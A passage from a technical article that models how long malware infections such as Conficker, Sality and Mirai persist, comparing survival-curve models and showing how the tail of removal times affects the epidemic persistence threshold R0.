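National differences explained how high infections peaked much better than how fast they declined. Technological development and unlicensed software use together accounted for 78% of the variation between countries in peak infections per user of a vulnerable Windows version. Other things equal, a country with a high rate of unlicensed use had a peak 5.5 times as high as one with a low rate. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, which blocks both the patch and Microsoft's removal tool.

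Asghari and colleagues compared the rate of decline in infections with how quickly people stopped using Windows XP and Vista, the main systems that Conficker could infect. The rank correlation was only 0.26. In many countries, the number of infected machines fell more slowly than the market share of these systems. Asghari and colleagues concluded that people with infected machines were less likely to upgrade than the average user. This is plausible for neglected machines, but new infections would also slow the decline.

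### A constant rate can leave infections for decades

Suppose that a million machines carry a worm that no longer spreads, and that each loses it independently at the median rate of 0.009 a week. While k machines remain infected, the average wait for the next removal is 1/(kγ) weeks. Adding up the waits from a million machines down to one gives the average time until the last removal:

(1/γ)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ (ln n + 0.58)/γ.

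For n = 1,000,000 this is 14.4/0.009, or about 1,600 weeks (31 years). About 9,300 machines would still be infected after ten years and 86 after twenty, even though every machine has the same constant hazard and an infection lasts just over two more years on average. Infections that remain after a decade therefore do not prove that removal times are heavy-tailed. Outbreak size alone also affects how long an outbreak takes to disappear, and at this rate every tenfold increase in the number of machines adds about five years.

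The straight lines on a logarithmic scale do not prove that removal times are exponential, because a sinkhole count is a snapshot and over-represents long infections. In the two-group example, slow hosts make up 92% of current infections in a steady state. If transmission stopped, the fast hosts would be clean within about two months. The count would then fall almost exactly exponentially, by 0.7% a week or 31% a year, which is close to Conficker's median rate. A modeller could not tell from the count alone that most new infections had ended within days.

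The record is also too short to determine the shape of the tail. In a country with the median rate of decline, infections fell only to about 17% of their peak between the end of 2010 and September 2014. An exponential curve and the curve (1 + t/245)⁻³, which has a power-law tail and where t is weeks since the peak, both reach 17% at the end of that period. Halfway through it, the exponential is at 42% and the power-law curve at 37%. After ten years, the power-law curve leaves 3.3% of infections, more than three times as many as the exponential. A high R² does little to distinguish such curves, because it depends mostly on how well they fit the large counts around the peak.

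### New infections hidden in the counts

The fall in the number of infected machines equals removals minus new infections. Measuring how long infections last would require following the same machines from year to year. The count still sets an upper limit on how many machines have stayed infected since the peak, because it includes those machines as well as any that caught the worm later. If the sinkhole saw the same share of infected machines throughout, at most about 17% of the machines infected at the peak in the median country stayed infected until September 2014. The true figure could be much lower.

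The decay rate γ is g, the average weekly removal rate of current infections, minus b, the number of new infections per existing infection per week. The median decay rate was 0.009, so g was at least 0.009 a week. Assuming a constant hazard, the average infected machine lost the worm after about two years if b was zero, but after about five months if b was 0.04 and g was 0.049. The count falls exponentially as long as the difference between g and b stays constant, even if both rates change.

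Asghari and colleagues treated the decline mainly as a measure of cleanup, reasoning that the attackers had lost and abandoned the botnet and that most other global defences, such as the patch, dated from early 2009. But the worm could still spread without its operators, and the companies and customers who caught it again show that it did. Transmission continued for years. The security company Trend Micro counted 2,564,618 infections in 2017, 41% of them in healthcare, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* (2017). This is a total for the year, so it cannot be compared with the number of machines in a sinkhole at one time, and it does not give a value for b.

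### Different national rates slow the global decline

Even if the number of infected machines falls exactly exponentially in each country, the worldwide total does not when the countries' rates differ. Suppose half of the infected machines are initially in countries where the number falls by 23% a year and half in countries where it falls by 50%. The total falls by 36% in the first year, close to the median rate, but by only 23% in the tenth.

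| Years after the peak | Left, two kinds of country | Share of these in slow countries | Left at the median rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 61% | 63% |
| 3 | 29% | 79% | 25% |
| 5 | 15% | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 99% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 0.3% | nearly 100% | 0.01% |

*An illustration with two of the national rates that Asghari and colleagues found.*

After ten years about 4% of the infections remain, compared with 1% if they had all declined at the median rate. No country's rate has changed, but the remaining infections are concentrated in countries where the decline was always slow. Someone who fitted a single exponential to the first year would find four times as many infected machines as expected a decade later, and might wrongly conclude that old infections had become harder to remove. The total does not have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because it eventually falls at the rate of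 the slowest country.

The same effect can arise within a country, between companies and households or between different providers' customers. Asghari and colleagues suggested comparing providers as future work. Their national curves show little sign of the decline slowing up to 2014, but differences between groups may take more than four years to become visible.

### Counts after 2014

The best check on these extrapolations would be the same hourly counts for later years. Most other published figures measure something else. Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*, for example, reports a Conficker Working Group estimate of more than 600,000 infected addresses. That estimate alone doesn't show a decline from nearly a million machines, because the number of unique addresses also depends on how long the count runs and how often addresses change.

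Hong Kong, which is not among the 62 countries, has a longer series. Its computer emergency response team, HKCERT, publishes the highest daily count of unique addresses contacting each botnet in each quarter. These daily maxima can be compared with one another, but not directly with hourly averages. The *Hong Kong Security Watch Report* (HKCERT, 2014) gives 3,527 Conficker addresses for the third quarter of 2013 and 2,597 a year later, a decline of 26%. The figure was 565 in the first quarter of 2019 (HKCERT, 2019) and 130 in the third quarter of 2024 (HKCERT, *香港保安觀察報告2024年第三季*, 2024).

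If the decline of 26% a year had continued, 122 addresses would have been left by then. A power law that starts in November 2008 and passes through the same two counts from 2013 and 2014 has an exponent of about −1.6 and predicts 517 addresses.

| Quarter | Counted | Exponential forecast | Power-law forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2019 | 565 | 655 | 1,029 |
| Q4 2023 | 179 | 153 | 559 |
| Q1 2024 | 203 | 142 | 544 |
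| Q3 2024 | 130 | 122 | 517 |

*Conficker addresses in Hong Kong (highest daily count in the quarter) and two forecasts from the counts for the third quarters of 2013 and 2014.*

The exponential is much closer every time. A steeper power law could match the 2024 count, but it would require a 43% decline between 2013 and 2014 instead of 26%. The count fell by an average of 29% a year from 2014 to 2019 and 23% a year from 2019 to 2024, which may be a slight slowdown of the kind a mixture of hosts would produce.

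The data are too uncertain to treat the match as exact. Both forecasts rest on only two counts, and quarterly maximums are noisy, as shown by the rise from 179 to 203 (HKCERT's *Hong Kong Security Watch Report 2024 Q1*, 2024) in early 2024. The 2014 figures also combine data from Shadowserver and the security company Arbor Networks, whereas HKCERT's *Hong Kong Security Watch Report 2023 Q3* (2023) lists only Shadowserver feeds for botnets, introduced in June 2021, and warns against comparing its statistics directly. This change of source could have raised or lowered the later counts, but the power law would fit the 2024 figure only if the change had left out about three-quarters of the infected addresses.

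The Hong Kong series supports a slow, roughly exponential decline in the number of infected machines over a decade, but only in one place. It still does not follow individual machines, so the removal times of new infections remain as uncertain as before.

### Sality and the age of a malware family

Sality, which first appeared in 2003, is even older than Conficker. The security company CrowdStrike, working with police and prosecutors in several countries, cut it off from its operator on 31 August 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that more than 15,000 infected machines were still connected at the time. The 23 years between those dates are the age of the malware family, not the removal time of any known infection.

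Sality attaches itself to program files and spreads when people share them over a network or on a removable drive, so its infections "regenerated continuously" without effort from the operator, according to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026). A family that spreads this way can last indefinitely even if every infection ends within weeks. One infected file on a shared drive can also reinfect a computer that its owner has just cleaned.

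Few of the 15,000 infections can date from 2003. If a million machines had caught Sality that year and lost it at Conficker's median rate, only about 21 would still have had it in 2026. The number infected in 2003 is unknown. Techzine's *Police take down 23-year-old Sality botnet* gives a peak of one million devices and a total of more than 11 million addresses over the botnet's lifetime, but it does not date the peak, so the rate of decline cannot be calculated from these figures.

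Counts of Sality can also rise sharply, which removal alone cannot explain. HKCERT recorded an increase from 18 addresses to 314 in Hong Kong between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. Either the malware infected many more machines or the sinkholes began to detect infections they had previously missed.

The 2026 operation against Sality cut infected machines off from the operator but left the malware on them. As with Conficker, removal now depends on the machines' owners, whom Shadowserver is trying to reach through internet providers and national response teams. Infected machines contact CrowdStrike's sinkholes, so researchers may soon have a new record of decline to study. But Sality can still spread through infected files without its operator, and the total number of infected machines will not distinguish those that stay infected from those that are reinfected. That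 would require records of when each machine appeared and disappeared.

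## Telling a heavy tail from a mixture of fast and slow hosts

Most of the Dutch provider's Windows infections ended within days, yet about a tenth lasted more than six months. A constant removal rate cannot produce that pattern, but several other models can. Those models give roughly similar predictions for the first year but very different ones for later years. They also imply different causes. Some hosts may be permanently slow to get cleaned, or each infection may become harder to remove as it ages.

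### Candidate models

| Model | Survival function S(t) | Hazard | Process it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−gt) | Constant | Every host has the same chance of cleaning each day |
| Weibull | exp(−(t/b)ᵏ) | Falls if k < 1, rises if k > 1 | Cleaning becomes steadily less or more likely with age |
| Lognormal | 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ) | Rises, then falls | Many independent factors multiply the delay |
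| Pareto-type | (1 + t/b)⁻ᵃ | a/(b + t) | Removal rates vary widely, or cleaning waits behind other tasks |
| Mixture of exponentials | p exp(−g₁t) + (1 − p) exp(−g₂t) | Falls to the slowest rate | There are a few distinct kinds of host |
| Never-removed fraction | c + (1 − c)S₀(t) | Falls to zero if S₀ is exponential | Nobody will ever clean some of the hosts |

*Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and S₀ is the survival function of the infections that do end.*

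Under the strict definition, the Weibull with k below 1, the lognormal and the Pareto-type distribution all have heavy tails, but a mixture of finitely many exponentials does not. A model in which a fraction c of hosts is never removed meets the definition trivially, because S(t) never drops below c.

The power law that Tang and colleagues use starts at a minimum time, before which no host recovers. This fits malware poorly when half of the infections appear on only one day. The Pareto-type form allows removals from the start and approaches the same power law as infections age.

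Infections that are never removed are hard to distinguish from infections that are removed very slowly. At a removal rate of 0.001 a day, about a sixth of infections are removed in six months, so in a short study the curve of remaining infections would be almost flat in both cases.

### Fitting models when some infections have not ended

Researchers usually fit such models by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. An infection that ended at age t contributes its probability density at that age, h(t)S(t). A censored infection contributes S(t), the probability of lasting longer than t. Taking logarithms gives

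ln L = Σ ln h(tᵢ) over removed infections + Σ ln S(tᵢ) over all infections.

For the exponential, the log-likelihood is d ln g − gT, where d is the number of removals and T is the total time under observation, including the censored infections. The best estimate of g is d/T. The ten infections in the earlier Kaplan-Meier example had six removals in 275 days of observation, so g is 0.022 a day and the mean time to removal is 46 days.

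The best Pareto-type fit to the same ten infections has a = 0.59 and b = 11 days. Its log-likelihood is −28.14, against −28.95 for the exponential. The Akaike information criterion, a common correction, in effect subtracts one for each fitted parameter, which puts the exponential slightly ahead. Ten infections are too few to choose between the two curves, yet after a year the exponential leaves 0.03% of infections and the Pareto-type curve leaves 12%. The Pareto-type curve also has an infinite mean, as any power law does when a is 1 or less.

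In daily reports, a host that appears only once has a recorded duration of zero, but its infection could have begun just after the previous report and ended just before the next one. If each report catches every infected host, an infection recorded as n days long lasted between n and n + 2 days, so it should contribute S(n) − S(n + 2) to the likelihood. Entering a duration of zero breaks several of the models. The lognormal formula takes the logarithm of zero, and the Weibull density with k below 1 is infinite at zero. If a host was already infected when observation began, its contribution must also be divided by S at the infection's age at that time.

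### Straight lines on log-log plots

A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, and researchers have often inferred power laws from such lines. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed that this inference can easily be wrong. They drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight. At that sample size, their formal test could not rule out a power law for any of the three.

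The slope of a fitted line can also mislead. Lines fitted to a histogram of 10,000 simulated values gave exponents between 1.2 and 1.5, when the true density exponent was 2.5. Lines fitted to the cumulative distribution came much closer, and maximum likelihood gave almost exactly 2.5.

Clauset and colleagues recommend estimating where the power law begins, then simulating many samples from the fitted curve to check whether the real data deviate from it unusually far. If they do not, the last step is to compare the likelihood of the power law with those of other distributions. For infection data, the simulated samples need the same censoring as the real data.

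On a log-log plot of S(t), the slope at age t is −t·h(t), so the line is straight wherever the hazard is inversely proportional to age. A mixture of a few groups of hosts can produce a nearly straight line. Suppose 69% of infections have a removal rate of 1 a day, 22% have 0.1, 7% have 0.01 and 2% have 0.001. The share left is 54% after one day, 16% after ten and 4.4% after 100. Each tenfold increase in age divides the share by about 3.5, which is close to a power law. If that pattern continued, about 0.4% of infections would remain after 10,000 days, but with these four groups only about one in a million would.

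### What one year of provider data can decide

The simplest test of the Dutch data is to compare each survival curve with an exponential of the same mean, using the means of 36, 19 and 108 days that Rodríguez and colleagues report.

| | Windows malware | Mirai | QSnatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after 7 days, exponential | 82% | 69% | 94% |
| Left after 7 days, observed | roughly half or fewer | roughly half or fewer | nearly 80% |
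| Left after 180 days, exponential | 0.7% | 0.008% | 19% |
| Left after 180 days, observed | about 10% | practically none | about 30% |

*Exponential predictions and the Kaplan-Meier curves of Rodríguez and colleagues.*

The Windows curve is clearly not exponential. At 180 days, about fifteen times as many infections remain as an exponential predicts. False alarms could explain some of the one-day sightings, but not the whole discrepancy. If half of the Windows records were false alarms of zero length, the real infections would average 72 days. An exponential with that mean leaves 8% after 180 days, but the observed share would be 20%.

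The 108-day mean for QSnatch is too low because some infections had not ended when observation stopped. Dividing the total observed time by the number of removals gives a mean of about 119 days, and an exponential with that mean leaves 22% of infections after 180 days. The observed share is 30%, with a standard error of at least 3 percentage points, so the gap at 180 days is weaker evidence against an exponential than the 108-day mean suggests. The first week provides stronger evidence, because about a fifth of QSnatch infections had ended by then, compared with 6% under the exponential.

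Rejecting the exponential does not establish a power law. A quarter of the Windows infections lasted at least 26 days and about a tenth lasted more than 180. Many curves pass through both points:

| Tail | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential after day 26 | 3.3% | 0.04% | practically 0 |
| Weibull | 6.3% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Lognormal | 6.6% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Power law | 7.2% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
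| 3% never removed, the rest exponential after day 26 | 4.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

*Share of Windows infections left under five curves that all have 25% left at 26 days and 10% at 180 days.*

Even if the provider had followed all 425 Windows infections for 300 days, the number still active would probably not have distinguished the Weibull, lognormal and power law, which predict 31, 32 and 33. Chance alone would move the count by about five. The exponential tail predicts 21, so such a study might have excluded it, but the provider observed far fewer hosts for that long. In a deliberately difficult test, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 observations beyond the start of a power law to locate that start reliably. Only about 106 of the Windows infections lasted 26 days or more.

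The data do put an upper limit on the fraction of infections that are never removed. Such infections must still be active when the study ends, and only 3% of the Windows infections and 9% of the QSnatch infections were still active then. None of the 107 Mirai infections was, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 3%. These limits assume that infected hosts kept appearing in the reports, since a host that stopped appearing would count as clean even if it were still infected.

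### How constant rates can produce a power law

Even a perfectly measured power law would leave its cause open. Suppose that each host has its own removal rate g, which never changes, and that the rates vary between hosts according to a gamma distribution. This is a flexible distribution for positive quantities, with density

f(g) = bᵃ gᵃ⁻¹ exp(−bg)/Γ(a).

The parameter a sets the shape, b sets the scale, and the average rate is a/b. The constant Γ(a) makes the total probability equal to 1. A host with rate g stays infected until time t with probability exp(−gt), so for the whole population

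S(t) = ∫ exp(−gt) f(g) dg = (bᵃ/Γ(a)) ∫ gᵃ⁻¹ exp(−(b + t)g) dg.

The last integral has the same form as the one that defines the gamma function, and it equals Γ(a)/(b + t)ᵃ. Therefore

S(t) = (b/(b + t))ᵃ = (1 + t/b)⁻ᵃ.

This is the Pareto-type distribution, which has a heavy tail in the strict sense even though every host has a constant hazard. The population's hazard, a/(b + t), is the average removal rate of the hosts still infected at age t. It falls as the fast hosts drop out, as in the two-group example.

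With a = 1 and b = 10 days, the average removal rate is 0.1 a day. A tenth of infections remain after 90 days and a hundredth after 990. The tail depends on very few hosts, since the 1% with rates below 0.001 a day carry about two-thirds of the infections that remain after three years.

The tail is heavy because a gamma distribution includes rates arbitrarily close to zero, but real machines eventually break or go out of use. The Register described a Trend Micro graph as suggesting that infections not cleaned quickly tend to linger, possibly until the owner replaces the machine. If retirement adds 0.001 a day to every host's rate, S(t) gains a factor of exp(−0.001t), which makes the tail light. In the example, the share left after 90 days falls only from 10% to 9.1%, but the share left after ten years falls from 0.27% to 0.007%. A study lasting a few months could hardly detect the difference.

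Suppose instead that all hosts are identical and that the hazard of every infection falls with age as a/(b + t). S(t) is then exactly the same as for the mixture. If each host contributes one infection, the two models give every possible data set the same likelihood, so a larger sample cannot distinguish them. Any mixture of constant-rate hosts has this problem, because identical hosts with the mixture's overall hazard would have the same survival function.

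In a mixture of hosts with constant removal rates, the overall hazard can only fall or stay level, so a hazard that clearly rises at some age rules out such a mixture. The interviewed QSnatch customers acted only after hearing from the provider, so the removal rate can change within a host.

Putting updates last could also plausibly give a single host's waiting time a power-law tail. *Effects of Diversity and Procrastination in Priority Queuing Theory* (Saichev and Sornette, 2009) models a computer user who installs an update only after finishing every other task. The backlog rises and falls like a random walk as tasks arrive and the user completes them, and the user installs the update when the backlog first reaches zero. If tasks arrive exactly as fast as the user completes them, the share of users still waiting after time t falls in proportion to t to the power −1/2, so it halves each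 time t quadruples.

If the user works a little faster than tasks arrive, the power-law tail eventually becomes exponential. In the version with random arrivals and completions, this happens after about a year for someone who receives one task a day on average and is busy 90% of the time. If tasks arrive faster than the user can complete them, the update may never happen.

Saichev and Sornette then let the balance between arriving and completed tasks differ from person to person. This changes the exponent, for example from 1/2 to 1 when the differences are spread smoothly around an even balance. An observed exponent can therefore reflect both delays within each host and differences between hosts.

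### Repeated infections and measured traits

Repeated infections of the same host can help distinguish the two explanations. If hosts differ permanently, a host that took a long time to clean once will probably take a long time again. If all hosts are alike and each recovery time is independent of the earlier ones, as Tang and colleagues assume, the first duration does not help predict the second.

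In the gamma model, if a host's first infection lasts t₁ days, its removal rate then follows a gamma distribution with parameters a + 1 and b + t₁, so its second infection should last (b + t₁)/a days on average. With a = 2 and b = 100 days, the expected length of the second infection is 55 days after a first infection of 10 days, and 300 days after one of 500 days. If hosts are identical, the expected length is 100 days in both cases.

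Zhu and Peng (2019), in *Global Regularity and Individual Variability in Dynamic Behaviors of Human Communication*, used repeated events in this way for web browsing and file sharing. The time between a person's activities followed a power law across the population, but the exponent differed between individuals. They warn against the ecological fallacy of assuming that a pattern in a group also describes each member.

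Data on repeated infections are harder to collect. Over nine months at a Swiss university, Raftopoulos detected 4,358 infections but only 239 hosts with more than one. Most of these hosts were on changeable networks in student labs and recreation areas, used mainly by private laptops. He identified machines by IP address, so a second infection could belong to a different laptop. A short study also misses repeats after long infections. In a nine-month study, a host infected for eight months has only one month left to be reinfected. An owner who has dealt with one infection may also act faster the next time, which would hide a lasting difference between hosts.

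A researcher can also split the hosts by measured traits, such as operating system, network or type of owner, and estimate the hazard in each group. If the overall hazard falls steeply but is nearly level within each group, differences between the groups explain most of the fall. In the two-group example, splitting the hosts by whether they had a security team would explain all of it. If the hazard still falls within the groups, unmeasured differences might be responsible, so this method cannot prove that infections become harder to remove with age.

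Some of the unevenness in the Dutch Windows data may come from combining different malware families. But Mirai is a single category and its removal times are about as uneven, so combining families cannot be the only cause.

Host traits may also matter less than they appear to. *Patch Me If You Can* (Sarabi, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) separated the effects of users and software vendors on more than 400,000 Windows machines running four applications. Whether a machine was vulnerable depended partly on how promptly its user installed patches, but more on how often new flaws became public and how quickly vendors released patches. A machine can therefore spend a long time vulnerable even if its owner is not unusually careless.

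### Published fits to patching delays

The most detailed published fits are of patching delay, the time from an update's release to its installation, which differs from the duration of an infection. A patch fixes the vulnerability that malware uses but may leave existing malware in place, and an owner can delete malware without installing the patch. Data on patching delays also include machines that are never infected, whereas infections are more common on machines whose owners patch late. A distribution of patching delays is therefore a reasonable guide to which shapes to try, but its parameters should not be used in the removal term of an epidemic model.

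In *Quantification of deviations from rationality with heavy-tails in human dynamics* (2010), Maillart, Sornette and colleagues studied how long people kept using outdated versions of Firefox, Opera, Chrome and Safari. Using more than three years of daily logs from Google's web servers, they measured the share of users who still had an old version after its replacement came out. They fitted the priority-queue model to 44 browser versions, with the balance between arriving and completed tasks normally distributed across users.

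The shape of the decline varied between browser versions. Use of Firefox 3.0.3 declined as a power law with an exponent of about 0.5, the value that the queue model predicts for an even balance. The decline of Firefox 1.5.0.8 was essentially exponential. Firefox 1.5.0.11 and Safari 2 followed power laws, with exponents of about 0.9 and 0.3, and then began to level off. Maillart and colleagues interpret the levelling as a sign that some users would never update, although a group of very slow users would produce the same pattern at first.

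The Firefox versions probably had similar kinds of users, yet one declined exponentially and others as power laws. The shape of the decline seems to depend on the particular update as well as on the people installing it, so an exponent measured for one kind of malware may not apply to another.

The fits do not show that a power law is better than the other candidates. Maillart and colleagues compare it only with exponential decline and a plateau, which are other regimes of their own model, and report no likelihood comparison with a lognormal, a Weibull or a mixture of exponentials. They also fitted shares of a population rather than individual delays, so the fits cannot show whether the same people were slow each time.

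There is less evidence on infections themselves. Saichev and Sornette cite earlier work in which activity from the Blaster worm, which appeared in 2003, declined over several years as a power law with an exponent of at most 1. They treat this activity as a measure of unpatched machines. But Blaster could infect new machines during those years, so the decline reflects both removal and transmission, as Conficker's national counts do.

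*MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, comes closer to giving a distribution of infection times. Mozi is a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices, and in late 2023 someone sent it an update meant to remove the malware. Nearly two years later, Mohammed and colleagues still found about 12,500 infected hosts a day. They plot how long individual hosts remained visible through infection attempts on a small set of monitored addresses, from an hour to about 150 days. An infected device that tried other targets, or changed its own address, would seem to have a shorter lifetime than it did. The shape of the tail would therefore mean little unless the candidate models were fitted with a correction for missed sightings.

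## Calculating the persistence threshold from removal times

Survival curves that fit a year of data equally well can lead to opposite predictions about whether the malware will persist. If hosts mix at random and each infected host infects others at a constant rate, the mean is the only feature of the removal times that affects whether the malware persists. The mean is the area under the survival curve, and much of that area can lie beyond the end of a study.

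### R0 as an area

Suppose that an infected host infects β others a day for as long as its infection lasts, and that almost all the hosts it reaches are uninfected. A share S(t) of infections is still active at age t, and each of these causes β dt new infections between ages t and t + dt. Adding up over all ages gives

R0 = β ∫₀^∞ S(t) dt = βE[T],

where E[T] is the mean removal time. With a constant hazard g the area is 1/g, and the formula becomes the familiar R0 = β/g.

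The threshold at R0 = 1 does not depend on the shape of S(t) either. One infection causes R0 others on average, those cause R0², and so on. If R0 is below 1, the average total is 1 + R0 + R0² + … = 1/(1 − R0), which is finite. If R0 is above 1, the average number of new infections grows with every generation. Ball, Britton and Neal (2014), in *On expected durations of birth-death processes*, call such results insensitive, because removal times affect them only through their mean.

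In the two-group example the mean is 109 days, so malware persists if β is above 1/109, or 0.0092 per day. The threshold would be the same if every infection lasted exactly 109 days. At β = 0.02, R0 is 2.18. An infection on a fast host causes 0.2 new infections on average and one on a slow host causes 20, so the slow tenth of hosts contributes 2.0 of the 2.18.

The formula requires β to stay constant as an infection ages. *The Failure of R0* describes a more general version, which multiplies S(t) by the infection rate at age t before taking the area. This can change R0 greatly, because long infections matter for persistence only if old infections still spread. If the hosts in the two-group example transmitted at 0.02 a day for only 30 days, perhaps because their targets then installed a patch, the relevant area would be 11.5 days and R0 would be 0.23.

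The formula also assumes that slow hosts transmit at the same rate as the others. If rates differ between groups and every host is equally likely to catch the malware, R0 is the sum over all groups of the group's share of hosts times its β times its mean removal time. If the slow hosts transmitted at 0.01 a day instead of 0.02, R0 would fall from 2.18 to 1.18.

### The same threshold in SIS models

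Researchers have derived the same threshold for SIS models with general removal times. Cator, van de Bovenkamp and Van Mieghem (2013), in *Susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemics on networks with general infection and cure times*, did so by counting infections over a long period. Take a network in which every host has k neighbours and is infected for a share v of the time. Over a long period Z, each host goes through vZ/E[T] infections. During each one it makes an average of M attempts to infect each neighbour, and a share 1 − v of the attempts find that neighbour uninfected. In a steady state, the successful attempts on a host must equal the number of infections it goes through:

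k × (vZ/E[T]) × M × (1 − v) = vZ/E[T].

The factor vZ/E[T] cancels, leaving kM(1 − v) = 1. This has a solution with v above zero only if kM > 1. If attempts on each neighbour occur at a constant rate β, then M = βE[T] for any distribution of removal times, and the condition is kβE[T] > 1. Because β is the rate per neighbour, kβ corresponds to β in a well-mixed population. In networks where hosts have different numbers of neighbours, the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix replaces k.

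Tang and colleagues derived the same condition with a different method, tracking the age of every infection as Kermack and McKendrick had done. They assumed that infection attempts occur at a constant rate, that removal times are independent of one another and that hosts have similar numbers of neighbours. In *Endemic behaviour of SIS epidemics with general infectious period distributions*, Neal (2014) also found that removal times in a well-mixed population affect R0 only through their mean.

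Both network derivations use a mean-field approximation, which treats the infections of a host and its neighbours as independent. But a host that has just caught malware from a neighbour has at least one neighbour it cannot infect, because that neighbour is already infected. The approximation works best when hosts have many neighbours. On networks with fewer connections, the shape of S(t) may still matter. In the simulations in *SIS Epidemics on Network with Non-Markovian Curing Process*, changing the shape moved the threshold even when the mean stayed fixed.

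The published simulations hardly test the result for very uneven removal times. Cator and colleagues mostly varied the timing of infection attempts and kept removal times exponential. Tang and colleagues simulated 2,500 hosts with 4, 6 or 10 neighbours each, using exponential, lognormal and power-law removal times. Infections took hold at somewhat higher values of β than the theory predicts, especially when hosts had few neighbours. Tang and colleagues attribute this to outbreaks that died out by chance.

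Their power law falls steeply after its minimum time, with S(t) proportional to t⁻³. The standard deviation of its removal times is only 0.58 times the mean, so they are more regular than exponential ones. The ratio is 1.3 for the lognormal, compared with about 2 for the Dutch Windows infections and 4 in the two-group example. The mathematics therefore supports applying the threshold to malware that lingers for years more than these simulations do. All of these derivations require a finite mean removal time.

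### Errors in setting a constant rate

A constant-rate model gives the right threshold if its removal rate is 1/E[T], where E[T] is the mean removal time. Modellers often estimate the rate from something else, and uneven removal then makes the threshold wrong, usually too high.

One such mistake is to average the hosts' removal rates, which in the two-group example at β = 0.02 gives R0 = 0.02/0.0901 = 0.22 instead of 2.18. For any β between 0.0092 and 0.0901 per day, a model with the averaged rate predicts that the malware will die out when it actually persists. Averaging the rates never overestimates R0, because the average of 1/g is never smaller than 1 divided by the average of g.

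The size of the underestimate depends on how many hosts have removal rates near zero. If rates follow the gamma distribution that produces the Pareto-type curve (1 + t/b)⁻ᵃ, the average rate is a/b and the mean removal time is b/(a − 1) for a > 1. Using the average rate therefore underestimates R0 by a factor of a/(a − 1). This factor is 2 at a = 2 and 11 at a = 1.1, and it grows without bound as a approaches 1.

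Another mistake is to calculate the mean removal time from the median by assuming an exponential distribution, in which the mean is the median divided by ln 2, or 1.44 times the median. Mirai infections at the Dutch provider had a median of one day, which would imply a mean of 1.4 days, but Rodríguez and colleagues measured a mean of 19. In a model based on the median, each infected device would have to infect 0.69 others a day for Mirai to persist, compared with only 0.053 in a model based on the measured mean. Reinfections may account for some of the 19 days, but they are unlikely to explain a thirteenfold difference.

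Calculating the removal rate from the median, as if removal times were exponential, gives an infinite rate for Windows malware, because its median removal time was zero. The method works for QSnatch because its removal times were about as spread out as exponential ones. Its median of 76 days implies a mean of 110, close to the measured 108.

A study can also end too early. Suppose that the true survival function is

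S(t) = (1 + t/10)^(−1/2),

with t in days. The area under it up to day L is 20(√(1 + L/10) − 1). After a year of observation this is 102 days, and after ten years it is 363. At β = 0.005 a day, the first figure gives R0 = 0.51 and the second gives 1.81. The estimate passes 1 after 1,200 days, so a study shorter than three years and four months would conclude that the malware could not sustain itself.

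Allowing for censoring with an exponential model doesn't help much. After a year, 84% of infections have ended. Dividing the total observed time by the number of removals raises the estimated mean removal time to 122 days and the estimated R0 to 0.61. This assumes that the remaining 16% will end at the same average rate, although their long survival suggests they will end more slowly.

The Dutch Windows data leave the same uncertainty. The five tails already fitted to them imply very different areas beyond day 180:

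| Tail | Day 180 to ten years | Day 180 onward, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential after day 26 | 17 days | 17 days |
| Weibull | 74 days | 104 days |
| Lognormal | 98 days | 455 days |
| Power law | 133 days | infinite |
| 3% never removed, the rest exponential after day 26 | 114 days | infinite |

*What infections older than 180 days add to the mean removal time, under five curves that agree at 26 and 180 days.*

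The first 180 days contribute roughly 30 days to the mean removal time under each curve. At β = 0.01 a day, R0 is about 0.5 with the exponential tail but about 1.6 with the power law, even if no infection lasts more than ten years. A year of data cannot establish whether R0 for such malware is above or below the persistence threshold of 1.

Data from a short study can show that malware will persist, but not that it will die out. The area under the survival curve up to the end of observation is a lower bound on the mean removal time, so multiplying it by β gives a lower bound on R0. If that bound is above 1, the malware persists whatever the tail looks like. For QSnatch, a mean of at least 108 days implies persistence for any β above 0.0093 a day, as long as the model's other assumptions hold and the recorded durations do not include reinfections.

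### Infinite means and device retirement

The area under (1 + t/10)^(−1/2) grows without limit as t increases, so the mean removal time is infinite. R0 is therefore also infinite for every β above zero, so formally there is no threshold. The same holds for any power law whose exponent a is 1 or less, and for any population in which some infections are never removed. The browser updates that Maillart and colleagues studied had exponents of about 0.3 to 0.9, so a model that uses one of these curves will have an infinite mean removal time.

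We can infer little about a typical infection from an infinite R0. With this curve and β = 0.005 a day, 69% of infections end without causing any others. R0 is infinite because a few infections last for centuries. At β = 0.0005, the average number of new infections caused by each infection would take about 280 years to reach 1.

No computer lasts that long. If owners replace devices with clean ones at a constant rate of m per day, S(t) is again multiplied by exp(−mt), which makes the area under it finite and restores the threshold.

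| Average device lifetime | Mean removal time | R0 at β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days (2.7 years) | 159 days | 0.79 |
| 2,000 days (5.5 years) | 232 days | 1.16 |
| 4,000 days (11 years) | 335 days | 1.68 |
| Unlimited | infinite | infinite |

*The effect of device retirement when S(t) would otherwise be (1 + t/10)^(−1/2).*

R0 passes 1 at an average device lifetime of 4.2 years. Whether this malware persists therefore depends on how long people keep their devices, even though more than half of its infections end within about a month. A modeller who uses a power law with a small exponent needs to know how long devices last, because the removal data alone do not determine R0.

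Retirement matters in the same way for hosts that nobody cleans. If these hosts make up a fraction c of infections and devices last D days on average, they add cD days to the mean. With 3% never cleaned and a lifetime of 1,500 days, they add 45 days, which is more than the 36-day mean that Rodríguez and colleagues measured for all Windows infections.

### How fast an infection grows above the threshold

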